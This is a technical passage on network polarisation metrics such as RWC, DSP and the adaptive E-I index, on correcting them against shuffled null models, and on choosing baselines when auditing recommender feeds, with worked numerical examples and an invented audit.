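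None of the eight measures was reliably zero on random networks. Shuffled networks with the original degrees often had RWC scores nearly as high as those of the real networks, and some scored higher. RWC tended to be higher in smaller and sparser shuffled networks, with rank correlations of −0.67 for size and −0.68 for average degree. ARWC, as intended, did not depend on size, but it approached zero only when the network was dense enough. Both scores were higher when a few accounts had very high degrees.

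Two networks show how much this can matter: #leadersdebate, about a debate before the British general election of May 2015, and #translaw, from the Finnish data.

| Network | RWC | Average RWC after shuffling | Denoised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| #leadersdebate | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| #translaw | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

The denoised score is the observed score minus the average for the shuffled networks. #translaw looks more divided than #leadersdebate on the raw score, but less divided after the correction. About half of the #leadersdebate score remains, while the #translaw score falls to −0.06. The #translaw network was therefore no easier to split than a random one with the same degrees, though Finns may still have disagreed about the law.

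### Where the excess comes from

Much of the excess comes from the division into sides, because METIS can find equal splits that cut far fewer than half the edges even in a random network. *Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs* (2015) gives a formula for the best one. With *n* accounts and average degree γ, the smallest number of edges that an even split can cut is approximately

*n*(γ/4 − *P*√(γ/4))

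where *P* is a constant of about 0.763. The network has *n*γ/2 edges, so the share cut is 1/2 − *P*/√γ. That is 42 per cent for an average degree of 100 but only about 26 per cent for an average degree of 10. In the sparser network, nearly three-quarters of the edges would then run within "sides" that mean nothing.

The formula is accurate only for fairly high degrees, but the problem gets worse in sparser networks. *The Peculiar Phase Structure of Random Graph Bisection* (Percus, Istrate and colleagues, 2008) notes that a random network with an average degree below about 1.39 can usually be halved without cutting any edge. Below that degree, the largest connected piece holds less than half the accounts, so the pieces can be divided into two halves. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä scored only the largest connected piece of each network, which rules out this extreme case. But a sparse connected piece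 resembles a tree, and cutting one edge of a tree separates a branch. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) shows that trees and treelike networks have high modularity for this reason.

Density also distorts measures for networks whose edges are marked as friendly or hostile. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) tested several such measures on artificial networks in which these marks no longer matched any division into camps. Across the range of densities, one common measure varied by 0.607, while versions adjusted for the number of cycles varied by only 0.087.

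Hubs add to the excess when many accounts have just one edge, as people who retweeted a single politician do. Suppose 70 per cent of the accounts in a shuffled network each have one edge, to a hub. An algorithm that avoids cutting edges will put nearly all of them on the same side as their hub, so their walks end on the side where they started after one step. If walks from the other 30 per cent end on either side equally often, then *a* = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and RWC is 0.70. This probably explains much of the high score in the shuffled #translaw networks, which Salloum, Chen and Kivelä attribute to hubs trapping the walks.

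The inflation that Preti and colleagues traced to walks starting at hubs, which always count as staying at home, remains even if the sides have nothing to do with the network. Let *h* be the share of accounts that are hubs, and suppose that walks from all other accounts end on either side equally often. Then

*a* = *h* + (1 − *h*)/2 = (1 + *h*)/2

and RWC = 2*a* − 1 = *h*. With 10 per cent of accounts as hubs, a network with no division should score about 0.10. Preti and colleagues generated random networks of 10,000 accounts, assigned the sides at random, and found average ARWC scores between 0.106 and 0.115 with that share of hubs.

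By the same formula, ten hubs per side would give a score of only 0.002, but the RWC scores in their test were between 0.078 and 0.089. The gap arises because the version of the score that restarts walks measures the time they spend at hubs, which is short when there are few hubs. In a rough calculation with 5,000 accounts per side, an average degree of nine and a 15 per cent chance of restarting at each step, restarts land on own-side hubs for 0.03 per cent of the walk's time. Ordinary steps reach each side's hubs about 0.19 per cent of the time. Own-side hubs therefore receive 0.22 per cent of the walk's time and the other side's hubs 0.19 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.07.

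These random networks, which had no very large hubs and no sides fitted by a partitioning algorithm, scored about 0.1. The sparse shuffled networks of Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, which had very large hubs and fitted sides, averaged 0.45. The comparison is rough because the two sets also differ in size, but it suggests that starting walks at hubs causes much less of the excess than the partitioning algorithm and the large hubs do.

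### Shuffling and rescoring

The correction has five steps:

1. Compute the score for the observed network.
2. Shuffle the edges while keeping every account's degree.
3. Divide the shuffled network into sides by the original method, or keep the original labels. Choose hubs by the same rule as before, and compute the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Report the raw score, the average for the shuffled networks (the null mean), the denoised score and the standardised score.

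The standardised score is the denoised score divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. It measures how unusual the observed score is, not how large the division is. For example, a denoised score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a standardised score of 5, while a denoised score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives only 3, although the division is six times as large. The shuffled scores may not follow a bell curve, so it is safer to also report the share of shuffled networks that score at least as high as the observed one. *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes this kind of p-value for testing whether groups could be due to chance.

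Salloum, Chen and Kivelä shuffled each network 500 times, which left errors of 0.01 to 0.05 in the null means. An error of 0.05 would be too large for an audit meant to detect a difference of 0.10 between feeds, and more shuffles would reduce it. The auditor should also run enough walks on each shuffled network. Sampling error from the walks mostly averages out of the null mean, but it inflates the null standard deviation and so makes the standardised score too small.

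The standard way to shuffle is to swap the ends of two edges. If edges connect A to B and C to D, the swap connects A to D and C to B instead, and all four accounts keep their degrees. Another common method cuts every edge in half and joins the halves at random, then deletes duplicate edges and edges from an account to itself. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, warn that these deletions mostly affect high-degree accounts. This is a serious defect for RWC because those accounts are the hubs.

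Dutta and colleagues started with 1,000 swaps per edge to remove traces of the original network. After that, about two swaps per edge between samples were enough to make successive samples effectively independent for most sparse networks. A network with 30,000 edges would need 30 million swaps at the start and about 30 million more to draw 500 samples.

Randomising an exposure graph requires some adaptation because its edges have directions and weights. One option is to list every impression with its viewer and author, then shuffle the author column. This preserves the number of posts each viewer saw and the number of times the feed showed each author. It also treats each impression as a separate event. That choice has to be deliberate, because *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) shows that treating repeated edges as distinct or interchangeable can significantly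 affect the results. This shuffling method is a proposal. In *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2024) note that there are no established guidelines for measuring polarisation in weighted networks, and they left weights out of their own scores.

Correcting scores by shuffling also doesn't distinguish political camps from other groups. *Multifaceted polarisation and information reliability in climate change discussions on social media* applied the correction to four Twitter networks, with 100 shuffles each, and all four had positive denoised scores. One of the two highest was for the 2022 United Nations climate conference. The researchers suggest language as a possible reason for the high score, since the network included groups that wrote mostly in English, Portuguese, French or Spanish. More than 98 per cent of one Brazilian group's retweets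 stayed within the group, so the division was real, but it may have had little to do with climate policy.

### Keeping the labels or redoing them

If a partitioning algorithm chose the original sides, the same algorithm should divide every shuffled network again. The correction then tests whether the observed network splits more cleanly than a random network with the same degrees. *Statistical significance of communities in networks* (2009) explains that algorithms find the best groups they can even in random networks, so the observed split should be compared with the best result expected by chance, not the average one.

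If the sides came from a survey or party registration, the auditor should keep the labels. The correction then tests whether the labelled camps are further apart than they would be if edges were independent of the labels. The null mean will usually be low because, after shuffling, an ordinary account's label is unrelated to which hub its walk reaches first, and only the effect of walks that start at hubs remains. With equal sides, the null mean is about *h*.

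Unequal sides can change the null mean, depending on the version of RWC. With a 90/10 split and 10 per cent of accounts as hubs, the null mean rises from 0.10 to about 0.21 if the score conditions on where walks end and gives the sides equal weight, but stays at 0.10 if the score conditions on where walks start. The auditor should therefore use the same version for the shuffled networks as for the observed one.

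Mixing up the two procedures can make the denoised score too high or too low. If an auditor lets METIS choose the sides of a sparse network and then keeps those labels while shuffling, the shuffled networks will score close to zero, and the denoised score will still include everything METIS gained by fitting its split to the network. For #leadersdebate, most of the 0.27 that the correction should remove would remain. The denoised score can be too low if an auditor labels users by party but redoes the division in each shuffled network. With a party score of 0.30 and a null mean of 0.45, for example, the denoised score would be −0.15, and the parties would seem less separated than expected by chance even if they were clearly apart.

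Another option is to keep the edges fixed and shuffle only the labels. This preserves the network's whole structure, including its clusters, and tests whether the labels match those clusters. *From chambers to echo chambers* (2022) did this 100 times for climate believers and sceptics on Twitter, using the adaptive E-I index. The shuffled labels gave a mean score of 0.23, so an auditor can't assume that the baseline is zero.

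A stricter test keeps the labels, the degrees and the number of edges between the sides fixed. *Polaris* (Preti, Gionis and colleagues, 2024) describes a null model of this kind, which accepts a swap only if the number of edges between each pair of groups stays the same. It also allows repeated edges, so it can handle whole-number weights. If a network's RWC matches the average under this model, the score adds nothing to a count of cross-side edges. If the observed score is higher, the cross-side edges are arranged so that they separate the sides further, for instance because they involve only fringe accounts.

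### What correction gained on real networks

Salloum, Chen and Kivelä tested whether the scores could tell polarised networks from others. For the Finnish data, a researcher checked samples of tweets for signs of polarisation, such as us-versus-them language or strong attacks on opponents. About 47 per cent of all 203 networks counted as polarised. The researchers measured success with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

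Before correction, ARWC had the best Gini coefficient of the eight measures, at 0.53. RWC had 0.34 and the worst measure had 0.20. A low ARWC was good evidence that a network was not polarised, but a high one was weaker evidence that it was, because small, sparse networks with hubs also scored high. Subtracting the null mean improved the coefficients by 38 to 220 per cent. Every corrected measure then did better than uncorrected ARWC, and the differences between measures became small, so correcting the scores mattered more than which score was used.

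The labels have weaknesses. The team classified every network with "election" in a hashtag as polarised. The tweets they read when labelling networks also included some by the top accounts on each side of a computed partition, so the labels were not wholly independent of the network's structure. These choices could have affected the absolute figures, but they are unlikely to explain why all eight measures improved.

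### A measure without hubs

Preti and colleagues took a different approach and designed a measure that needs no correction on random networks. Diffusion-based structural polarization (DSP) treats every account as a possible start and a possible destination. The calculation works as follows:

1. Start a random walk at account *w*, and let it jump back to *w* with a fixed probability at each step. Record the share of time it spends at every other account.
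2. Ignore the time spent at *w* itself, and rescale the other shares so that they add up to 1. Repeat this for every account.
3. For each account *v*, add up the shares it received from walks that started on its own side, and divide by the total it received from all walks. Call the result *s*(*v*).
4. Average *s*(*v*) over side X to get *s*_X, and over side Y to get *s*_Y.

Preti and colleagues then define DSP through a random draw. It picks a side with equal probability, then an account *v* from that side, then a source side with a probability that depends on the size of the opposite side. The source's share of what reaches *v* counts as positive if the source is *v*'s own side and as negative otherwise. For two sides, the average over all draws simplifies to

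DSP = (*s*_X + *s*_Y)/2 − (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1))

In a large network, DSP is very nearly (*s*_X + *s*_Y − 1)/2. This resembles half of the simplest version of RWC, *a* + *b* − 1, but without hubs. DSP therefore ranges from about −0.5 to 0.5, and an auditor should double it before comparing it with RWC.

Suppose side X has 900 accounts and side Y has 100, and they all mix at random. About 90 per cent of what reaches an account in X then comes from X, and 10 per cent of what reaches an account in Y comes from Y. These two shares sum to 1, so DSP is 0 even though the sides differ in size. If the shares rise to 95 and 60 per cent, DSP rises to about 0.275.

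In an exposure graph with edges from viewer to author, walks arrive at authors, so *s*(*v*) describes an author's audience. To measure what reaches users, the auditor has to reverse the edges.

Preti and colleagues checked DSP on networks for which they could say in advance what a good measure should give:

- **A clique**, in which everyone is connected to everyone. DSP is exactly 0 for any division into sides. RWC and ARWC are positive.
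- **A ring of alternating sides**, in which both neighbours of each account belong to the other side. DSP is negative, as it should be, while RWC and ARWC again have a positive bias.
- **A half-split ring**, with one side on each half. DSP approaches its maximum.
- **A barbell**, in which a chain joins two cliques, one for each side. DSP approaches its maximum here too.

DSP averaged close to 0 on random networks of 10,000 accounts with randomly assigned sides. This held for average degrees of 3, 6 and 9 and for splits between the sides of 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10.

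That guarantee holds only if the labels are independent of the edges. When METIS splits a random network into two sides, the split itself makes *s*_X and *s*_Y large. With an average degree of 10, the best even split leaves about 74 per cent of edges within the sides. If walks restart so often that they rarely go beyond immediate neighbours, *s*_X and *s*_Y are about 0.74 and DSP is 0.24, almost half its maximum, even though the network has no real division. Longer walks would lower DSP but wouldn't restore the guarantee.

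This may help to explain DSP's modest result on real networks. Preti and colleagues tested it on the 183 Finnish networks, using partitioning algorithms to choose the sides. The area under the curve (0.5 for guessing) was 0.68, or 0.64 when walks restarted more often. They describe this as close to RWC's performance, which they had aimed to match rather than beat. In the earlier test, uncorrected ARWC had a Gini coefficient of 0.53, equivalent to an area of about 0.77, and all the corrected scores were higher. That test included twenty more networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that DSP can replace the correction when an algorithm chooses the sides.

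DSP did distinguish clearly between two networks with labelled users from the 2010 US midterm elections, scoring 0.41 for retweets and 0.06 for mentions. For networks linking members of Congress who sponsored the same bills, with parties as the sides, the score stayed below 0.16 in every session but generally rose over time.

The exact calculation requires a separate PageRank run for every account. To save time, Preti and colleagues tested random samples of accounts in 61 of the networks. They needed at least 20 per cent of the accounts for a good approximation and 40 per cent to keep the results stable between samples. On a platform with a million accounts, a 20 per cent sample would require 200,000 runs.

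### The dispute over correction

Preti and colleagues object to correcting a score after it has been computed. They argue that the choice of null model is arbitrary and that different choices give different baselines. They add that it is unclear whether to keep the labels, and that hundreds of shuffles take a lot of computing. They would rather remove the cause of the bias from the measure itself. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä concede part of this. They call their correction a patch and leave open the possibility of fundamentally different measures.

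Results on the reference networks support the objection. On the alternating ring, some measures that were correctly negative became less negative or even positive after correction. On the half-split ring and the barbell, correction often moved scores away from the maximum. Subtracting the null mean makes some loss unavoidable. If two completely divided networks both have an RWC of 1 but have null means of 0.45 and 0.10, their denoised scores are 0.55 and 0.90. A denoised score therefore has no fixed maximum, and an auditor should never publish it without the raw score and the null mean.

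For the half-split ring, how much of the score the correction removes depends on how the auditor labels the shuffled networks. Every account on a ring has two neighbours, so any shuffled version also consists of rings, and the auditor can always split it in half by cutting at most two edges. If the auditor divides each shuffled network again, it scores almost as high as the original, so the correction removes nearly all of the score. Keeping the original labels mixes the two sides in the shuffled networks, and the correction then removes little.

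The simple repair of excluding hubs as starting points works on random networks but fails on this ring, where ARWC fell to 0 when it should have been near 1. All accounts on a ring have the same degree, so there is no sensible way to choose hubs.

Rings and barbells reveal flaws in a definition, but no feed produces networks like them. The 203 Twitter networks are better evidence for an auditor because they are much closer to the data an auditor would have, and correction helped every measure on them. Correction takes a lot of computing time, but so does DSP. An average network in that collection has about 4,000 accounts, so exact DSP takes about 4,000 PageRank runs. The restart version of RWC takes two runs per network, or about 1,000 for the original and 500 shuffled copies, not counting the work of shuffling and dividing the copies. The gap widens on larger networks because exact DSP needs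 one run per account.

### The adaptive E-I index

The adaptive E-I index, the measure used in the Bluesky study, is much simpler and did well in both papers. Density here is the number of edges divided by the number of possible ones. If *d*_X and *d*_Y are the densities within the sides and *d*_XY is the density between them, the index is

(*d*_X + *d*_Y − 2*d*_XY) / (*d*_X + *d*_Y + 2*d*_XY)

The adaptive E-I index is 1 if no edges cross between groups and 0 if edges are equally dense everywhere. On the random networks of Preti and colleagues, it stayed within 0.001 of zero, while the ordinary E-I index reached 0.64 when the split was 90/10. The adaptive index also gave the desired values on the half-split ring and the barbell. In the classification of 203 networks, it had a Gini coefficient of 0.40 before correction and was among the best measures afterwards.

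Unlike the other paper, which assigned sides at random, *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks* chose them with METIS, a graph-partitioning program, so its index needed correcting. The paper therefore reported the index together with the part that the null model accounted for. Between the 2019 and 2023 Finnish elections, the index rose in retweet networks for all five topics studied. After correction with the null model, the increase was largest for climate and the economy.

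On an exposure graph with two equal sides, the index is the share of posts from the user's own side minus the share from the other side. It is 0.40 and 0.70 for the two invented feeds that had the same RWC but took 70 and 85 per cent of their posts from own-side accounts. But the index excludes indirect contact and gives a post by a party leader the same weight as a post by anyone else.

The index can also be unstable when one side is tiny. Suppose one side has 990 users and the other has 10, and 1 per cent of possible edges exist both within the larger side and between the sides. The ten minority users form only 45 pairs. If none of these pairs has an edge, the index is −0.33, and a single edge raises it to 0.23. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä found the index relatively insensitive to unequal sides, but the smallest side they tested was 10 per cent of the network. That is far larger than the minorities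 that Salloum and colleagues found in Bluesky's most polarised debates.

### Which correction suits an audit

An auditor who has fixed users' sides in advance should use RWC or ARWC with shuffles that preserve those labels. Fixing the labels avoids fitting a partition to the network, which is the largest source of excess, so the null mean should be low and easy to interpret. The shuffles also preserve the real degree distribution, whereas the guarantee for DSP assumes random networks without large hubs. If the two feeds being compared differ in density or in how much they favour hubs, each needs its own null mean.

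The adaptive E-I index is worth reporting alongside the corrected score because it takes very little computation and does not depend on the choice of hubs. If it rises while RWC stays flat, the feed may be changing how many same-side posts people see without changing which hubs the walks reach. DSP is a useful further check on networks of up to tens of thousands of accounts, particularly if RWC varies a lot with the number of hubs.

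Without reliable labels, the auditor has to let an algorithm find the sides, and run it again on every shuffled network. It makes sense to test first whether there are two groups at all. *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks* fits block models with one and two groups and keeps the one that describes the network more compactly. If one group is enough, it sets polarisation to zero, which avoids reporting a division that the algorithm created. A positive result is still only evidence of some division. *Communities and bottlenecks* points out that groups that beat a null model are not necessarily meaningful, so the auditor would have to read what the two groups post to learn whether they differ in politics, language or something else.

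## Comparing the feed with a baseline

A corrected score describes one network, but a claim about an algorithm requires two. The auditor builds one exposure graph from the audited feed and another from a baseline feed, subtracts from each score the average for its own shuffled networks, and takes the difference:

amplification = (audited RWC − audited null mean) − (baseline RWC − baseline null mean)

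The auditor can attribute this difference to the feed only if nothing else differs. Both graphs should cover the same users over the same dates and use the same side labels, score version and rule for choosing hubs.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* used a simpler measure, an amplification ratio that compares how likely users were to see a set of tweets under personalised ranking and in a control group with a chronological timeline. A ratio of 50 per cent means that users with the ranked timeline were 50 per cent more likely to see one of the tweets. This ratio can completely miss a division between two sides. Suppose a platform has 500 users on each side, and two party leaders write all the posts. In the baseline feed, each leader reaches 250 users on each side. In the ranked feed, each reaches all 500 users on their own side and nobody else. Both leaders still reach 500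 people, so the ratio is 0 per cent, but RWC rises from 0 to 1.

### Choosing the baseline

Compared with a chronological list, a platform's feed usually reorders posts, adds posts by strangers and personalises both the order and the additions. The baseline determines which of these differences the auditor tests.

| Baseline feed | What the difference measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological posts from followed accounts | Everything the platform adds to users' own follows | The algorithm may have influenced those follows |
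| The platform's ranking, followed accounts only | The effect of adding posts by strangers | Leaves out the effect of reordering |
| Random posts from a pool | The effect of selecting and ordering posts within that pool | Depends heavily on the pool |
| The most popular posts, the same for everyone | The effect of personalisation | Makes almost any personalised feed look divisive |
| The previous version of the feed | The effect of one change | Leaves out any division the previous version caused |

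An auditor who scores three feeds can separate the effect of reordering posts from the effect of adding posts by strangers. If the corrected scores are 0.30 for the chronological feed, 0.36 for a ranked feed of followed accounts and 0.33 for the full feed, reordering raises the score by 0.06 and adding strangers lowers it by 0.03. Comparing only the chronological and full feeds would show an increase of only 0.03 and would not reveal the two opposing effects.

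On X, the "Following" tab is no longer chronological by default. Gauthier and colleagues used it as their chronological feed in 2023, but X later began sorting it by predicted engagement and relevance, according to Social Media Today. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* quotes Musk as saying that Grok, the company's chatbot, ranks the posts and that users can still choose an unfiltered chronological order. An auditor could use the two settings as separate baselines, but would have to record which one each participant used.

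A chronological feed of followed accounts also reflects past exposure to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues compared users who had switched to the algorithmic feed with users who had stayed on the chronological one. After about seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of those who had switched, because they had followed new accounts. A baseline recorded today can therefore understate an algorithm's total effect. For example, a feed that scores 0.50 would be 0.05 above a baseline of 0.45 based on today's follows, but 0.20 above a baseline of 0.30 based on follows from before the algorithm.

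Chronological feeds also differ from one another. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 users with 12-post feeds for 30 days. With a chronological feed of everyone's posts, only 38.5 per cent of posts reached at least one user. When the feed reserved up to 60 per cent of its places for followed accounts, 93.1 per cent did. Chronological feeds can also contain prominent accounts and spam. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the median tweet among the top ten in participants' chronological timelines came from an author with about 140,000 followers. The paper also notes that the chronological timeline is open to spam in a way that the engagement-based one is not.

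The most important choice in a random baseline is the pool of posts it draws from. If everyone receives random posts from the whole platform, what people see is unrelated to their side, and the corrected score is about 0. Comparing the feed with this baseline wrongly attributes to the feed all the division in users' own follows. Drawing at random from the posts that each user's follows made available avoids this. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, drew its random lists from all the articles that the system had recommended to anyone on the same date. This baseline excludes articles that the system showed to nobody, so it keeps whatever bias the earlier filtering introduced.

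The same audit built popularity baselines by ranking articles by how often they appeared in other users' lists that day, or by clicks over the previous day or week. If everyone sees the same popular posts, walks from both sides reach the same hubs equally often and RWC is again about 0. But in the simulations of Morini and colleagues, ranking posts by popularity within a user's follows let the best-connected 5% of authors reach about 40 percentage points more users than they did under a chronological feed that also put follows first. Ranking by popularity across the whole platform gave them no such advantage. A popularity baseline restricted to follows can therefore have much larger hubs than the feed under audit.

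Comparing a feed with its previous version suits a platform that is deciding whether to release an update. Platforms usually do this by giving some users the old version and others the new. But both versions may learn from the same data during the test, which causes an error that Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. If the new version shows people more posts from the other side and they like them, the old version may learn from those likes and recommend such posts too. The measured difference would then be too small. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) traces the same bias to shared feedback loops and notes that separating the two algorithms' data also has drawbacks.

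Some audits compare users rather than feeds. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) ran left-leaning, right-leaning and politically balanced accounts on X, with the balanced accounts as the baseline. For each author, it averaged appearances per 1,000 tweets, added one to both the partisan and balanced averages, and divided the first by the second. An author with 9 appearances in left-leaning feeds and 4 in balanced feeds gets 10/5, an amplification of 100 per cent. This measures how partisan users' feeds differ from balanced users' feeds, but it cannot detect an effect that X's ranking has on everyone, because all the accounts used that ranking.

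### A full comparison in simulation

Federico Cinus, Marco Minici, Corrado Monti and Francesco Bonchi worked out the fullest protocol for comparing RWC with and without a recommender, in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*. They studied systems that suggest accounts to follow, and simulated the users as well as the network:

1. Generate a network of 400 accounts with about 5,500 follow links, and give each account an opinion between 0 and 1. Two settings vary. Modularity governs how many links stay within communities, and homophily is the chance that an account starts with its community's opinion instead of a random one.
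2. Run the network without a recommender, so that users influence each other only along existing links.
3. Run the same starting network with a recommender. Each time a user accepts a suggestion, the user also drops an existing link at random. After about 2,200 recommendations the recommender stops, and users continue to influence each other.
4. Score both final networks with the restart version of RWC. The sides are users with opinions below and above 0.5, and the hubs are accounts above the 95th percentile of degree.
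5. Subtract the first score from the second. Do this for 500 networks at each combination of settings, and test whether the two sets of results differ.

Cinus and colleagues repeated all their experiments with two models of influence. In the bounded-confidence model, a user's opinion moves towards another user's if the two opinions are within 0.2 of each other. In the epistemological model, users share evidence about a question that has a true answer.

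The results depended on the recommender. Personalised PageRank, which suggests accounts that a random walk often visits when it keeps restarting at the user, significantly raised RWC. So did SALSA, which Twitter used for its "Who to Follow" suggestions. The Jaccard index, which uses only the overlap between two accounts' immediate neighbours, slightly lowered it. In networks that were already divided, PageRank raised RWC less and SALSA could lower it, while Jaccard, unusually, added to the division.

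The pairing is the protocol's main strength because both runs start from the same network. The baseline is less realistic, since users change their links only when they accept a recommendation, so without a recommender nobody follows or drops anyone. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of the recommender's choices with the effect of replacing any links. A fairer baseline would replace the same number of links at random. Cinus and colleagues came close to this when they tested remedies by swapping some of PageRank's suggestions for random ones. Even a low rate of swapping reversed the increase in RWC.

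An audit would need to change two other choices. The study assigns sides from opinions that move during the simulation, so the same user can be on different sides in the two runs. It also compares raw scores without correcting them against shuffled networks, although the recommender may have changed the degrees.

### A rise in RWC without more agreement

Cinus and colleagues also measured the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of that user's neighbours. The table gives the changes that PageRank caused. Each cell gives the result for the epistemological model first, then the result for bounded confidence.

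| Homophily, modularity | Neighbour correlation | RWC | RWC if users tend to keep popular accounts | Neighbour correlation if users tend to drop those they disagree with | RWC if users tend to drop those they disagree with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.05 | −0.04, −0.03 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.38, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.95 | −0.04, −0.02 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.39 | 0.06, 0.13 |
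| 0.8, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.42, 0.76 | 0.16, 0.22 |
| 0.8, 0.95 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.15 |

In the first row, the recommender raised RWC by 0.13 but left users slightly less like their neighbours than they would have been without it. RWC also rose by 0.13 when homophily was high, so the rise hardly depended on whether opinions matched communities at the start. When users tended to drop accounts they disagreed with, the change in neighbour correlation went from −0.04 to 0.38 in the epistemological model, but the change in RWC went only from 0.13 to 0.16.

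Cinus and colleagues suggest that random-walk recommenders find candidates beyond a user's immediate neighbours, in the user's wider community, and so separate communities further. This explanation is hard to apply to the first row, where very few links stay within communities. Two other explanations seem worth testing, though both are inferences from the results and the paper proposes neither.

Favouring hubs raises RWC even if the share of own-side links stays the same, because walks reach a hub sooner and have less time to wander across sides. Suppose 60 per cent of links to hubs and 60 per cent of links to ordinary accounts lead to a user's own side. By the formula given earlier for two mirrored sides, RWC is 0.02 if hubs receive a tenth of all links and 0.11 if they receive half.

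The evidence that favouring hubs raises RWC is mixed. When users mostly dropped accounts with few links and so kept the hubs, the rise in RWC grew from 0.13 to between 0.16 and 0.18 in networks with low modularity. But when popular accounts from anywhere in the network replaced some of PageRank's suggestions, RWC fell. The formula fits both results if the effect depends on which side the hubs are on. If half of all links go to hubs but the hubs are evenly divided between the sides, RWC is 0. To raise RWC, a recommender would have to favour hubs that users were already likely to reach.

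The other explanation is that RWC is especially sensitive to recommenders built on random walks. PageRank finds accounts that walks from the user already tend to visit, and a new link to one of them makes those walks shorter and more frequent. If 60 per cent of a user's walks end at own-side hubs, and the user replaces one of ten typical links with a link to such a hub, the figure rises to 0.9 × 60 + 10 = 64 per cent. RWC then counts the same walks that the recommender has made more frequent. The results for Jaccard, which uses no walks and slightly lowered RWC, are consistent with this explanation.

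These explanations overlap, since random walks often visit hubs. A simulation could separate them by adding one recommender that uses walks but never suggests hubs, and another that suggests nearby hubs without using walks. In a live audit, a simple check is to compare RWC with the adaptive E-I index, which ignores hubs. If RWC rises and the index does not, the auditor should report a change in how users reach prominent accounts and not conclude that users see more of their own side.

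### Matching exposure

If people scroll further in one feed than in the other, that feed's exposure graph will be denser, which can lower its RWC without any change in the ranking. The formula for random networks in the previous section implies that a partitioning algorithm can keep about 65 per cent of edges within two meaningless halves when the average degree is 25, but only about 58 per cent when it is 100. A feed that leads people to read four times as much could therefore seem less divided than its baseline.

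The auditor can prevent this by counting the same number of impressions per user in both feeds. Gauthier and colleagues captured the first 100 posts that each participant would see under each setting. Cinus and colleagues fixed the number of links by removing one for every one they added, and Pisani and colleagues kept each user's views constant when they simulated a switch to a chronological feed. The posts should come from the same positions in both feeds, because the top of a ranked feed may differ from what appears after an hour of scrolling. Morini and colleagues found that longer feeds spread exposure over more authors, so the calculation is worth repeating for, say, 50, 100 and 200 posts.

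With matching, the comparison measures the effect of ranking per hundred posts but leaves out the effect of people spending more time on the platform. If that effect matters, the auditor can publish a second comparison based on what each user read.

Matching should not include features that the ranking determines, such as the number of different authors or the share of posts from hubs, because discarding posts to equalise them would remove part of the effect under study. The shuffled networks account for these features instead.

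An auditor also has to decide how to choose hubs, because the same rule can select different accounts in the two feeds. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts by news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in X's algorithmic feed, and posts by political activists 27 per cent more often, so the hubs might be newspapers in the baseline and activists in the ranked feed. The auditor can compute RWC once with hubs chosen separately in each graph, and once with a list fixed before the audit. If RWC rises only with separately chosen hubs, the increase comes from a change in which accounts are prominent.

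### An invented audit

A regulator obtains a platform's logs for 5,000 users who mostly see one another's posts. The auditor builds one graph from the first 100 posts in each user's ranked feed and another from the first 100 posts that a chronological feed would have shown. No opinion labels are available, so the auditor uses METIS to divide each graph into sides and runs it again on every shuffled copy.

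| | Chronological | Ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWC | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Null mean | 0.20 | 0.34 | +0.14 |
| Corrected score | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

The raw score is 0.10 higher for the ranked feed than for the baseline, but the null mean rose by more than that, so the increase doesn't show that ranking amplifies division. Each user has the same number of impressions in both feeds, so the null mean probably rose because the ranked feed gives more of them to a few very prominent accounts, which raises the score even of a random network.

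Concluding that ranking reduces division by 0.04 would be equally wrong. Suppose the auditor made only 25 shuffled copies of each graph, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. Each null mean would then have a standard error of 0.03, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.04. More shuffles would shrink this error, but the sign of the result would still depend on the method of correction. Instead of only subtracting the null mean, the auditor could then divide the result by the distance from the null mean to 1. That gives 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 for the chronological feed and 0.36/0.66 = 0.55 for the ranked one, which makes the ranked feed look slightly more divided.

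The auditor may report that the ranked feed had the higher raw score, that its greater concentration on prominent accounts could explain the increase, and that the audit found no clear evidence of amplification relative to a chronological feed. The concentration is also an effect of ranking and belongs in the report as a separate finding.

Because METIS divided each graph separately, the auditor should also state how many users were on the same side in both graphs. If many changed sides, the two scores describe different divisions. If opinion labels fixed in advance had defined the sides instead, both null means would probably be low and would nearly cancel out.

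### Why thousands of users can be one observation

Running more walks makes a network's score more precise, but it does not show how much the score would vary in another week or among other users. Each feed in the hypothetical audit produced one network, so the comparison gives only one difference in scores, even with 5,000 users and a million walks.

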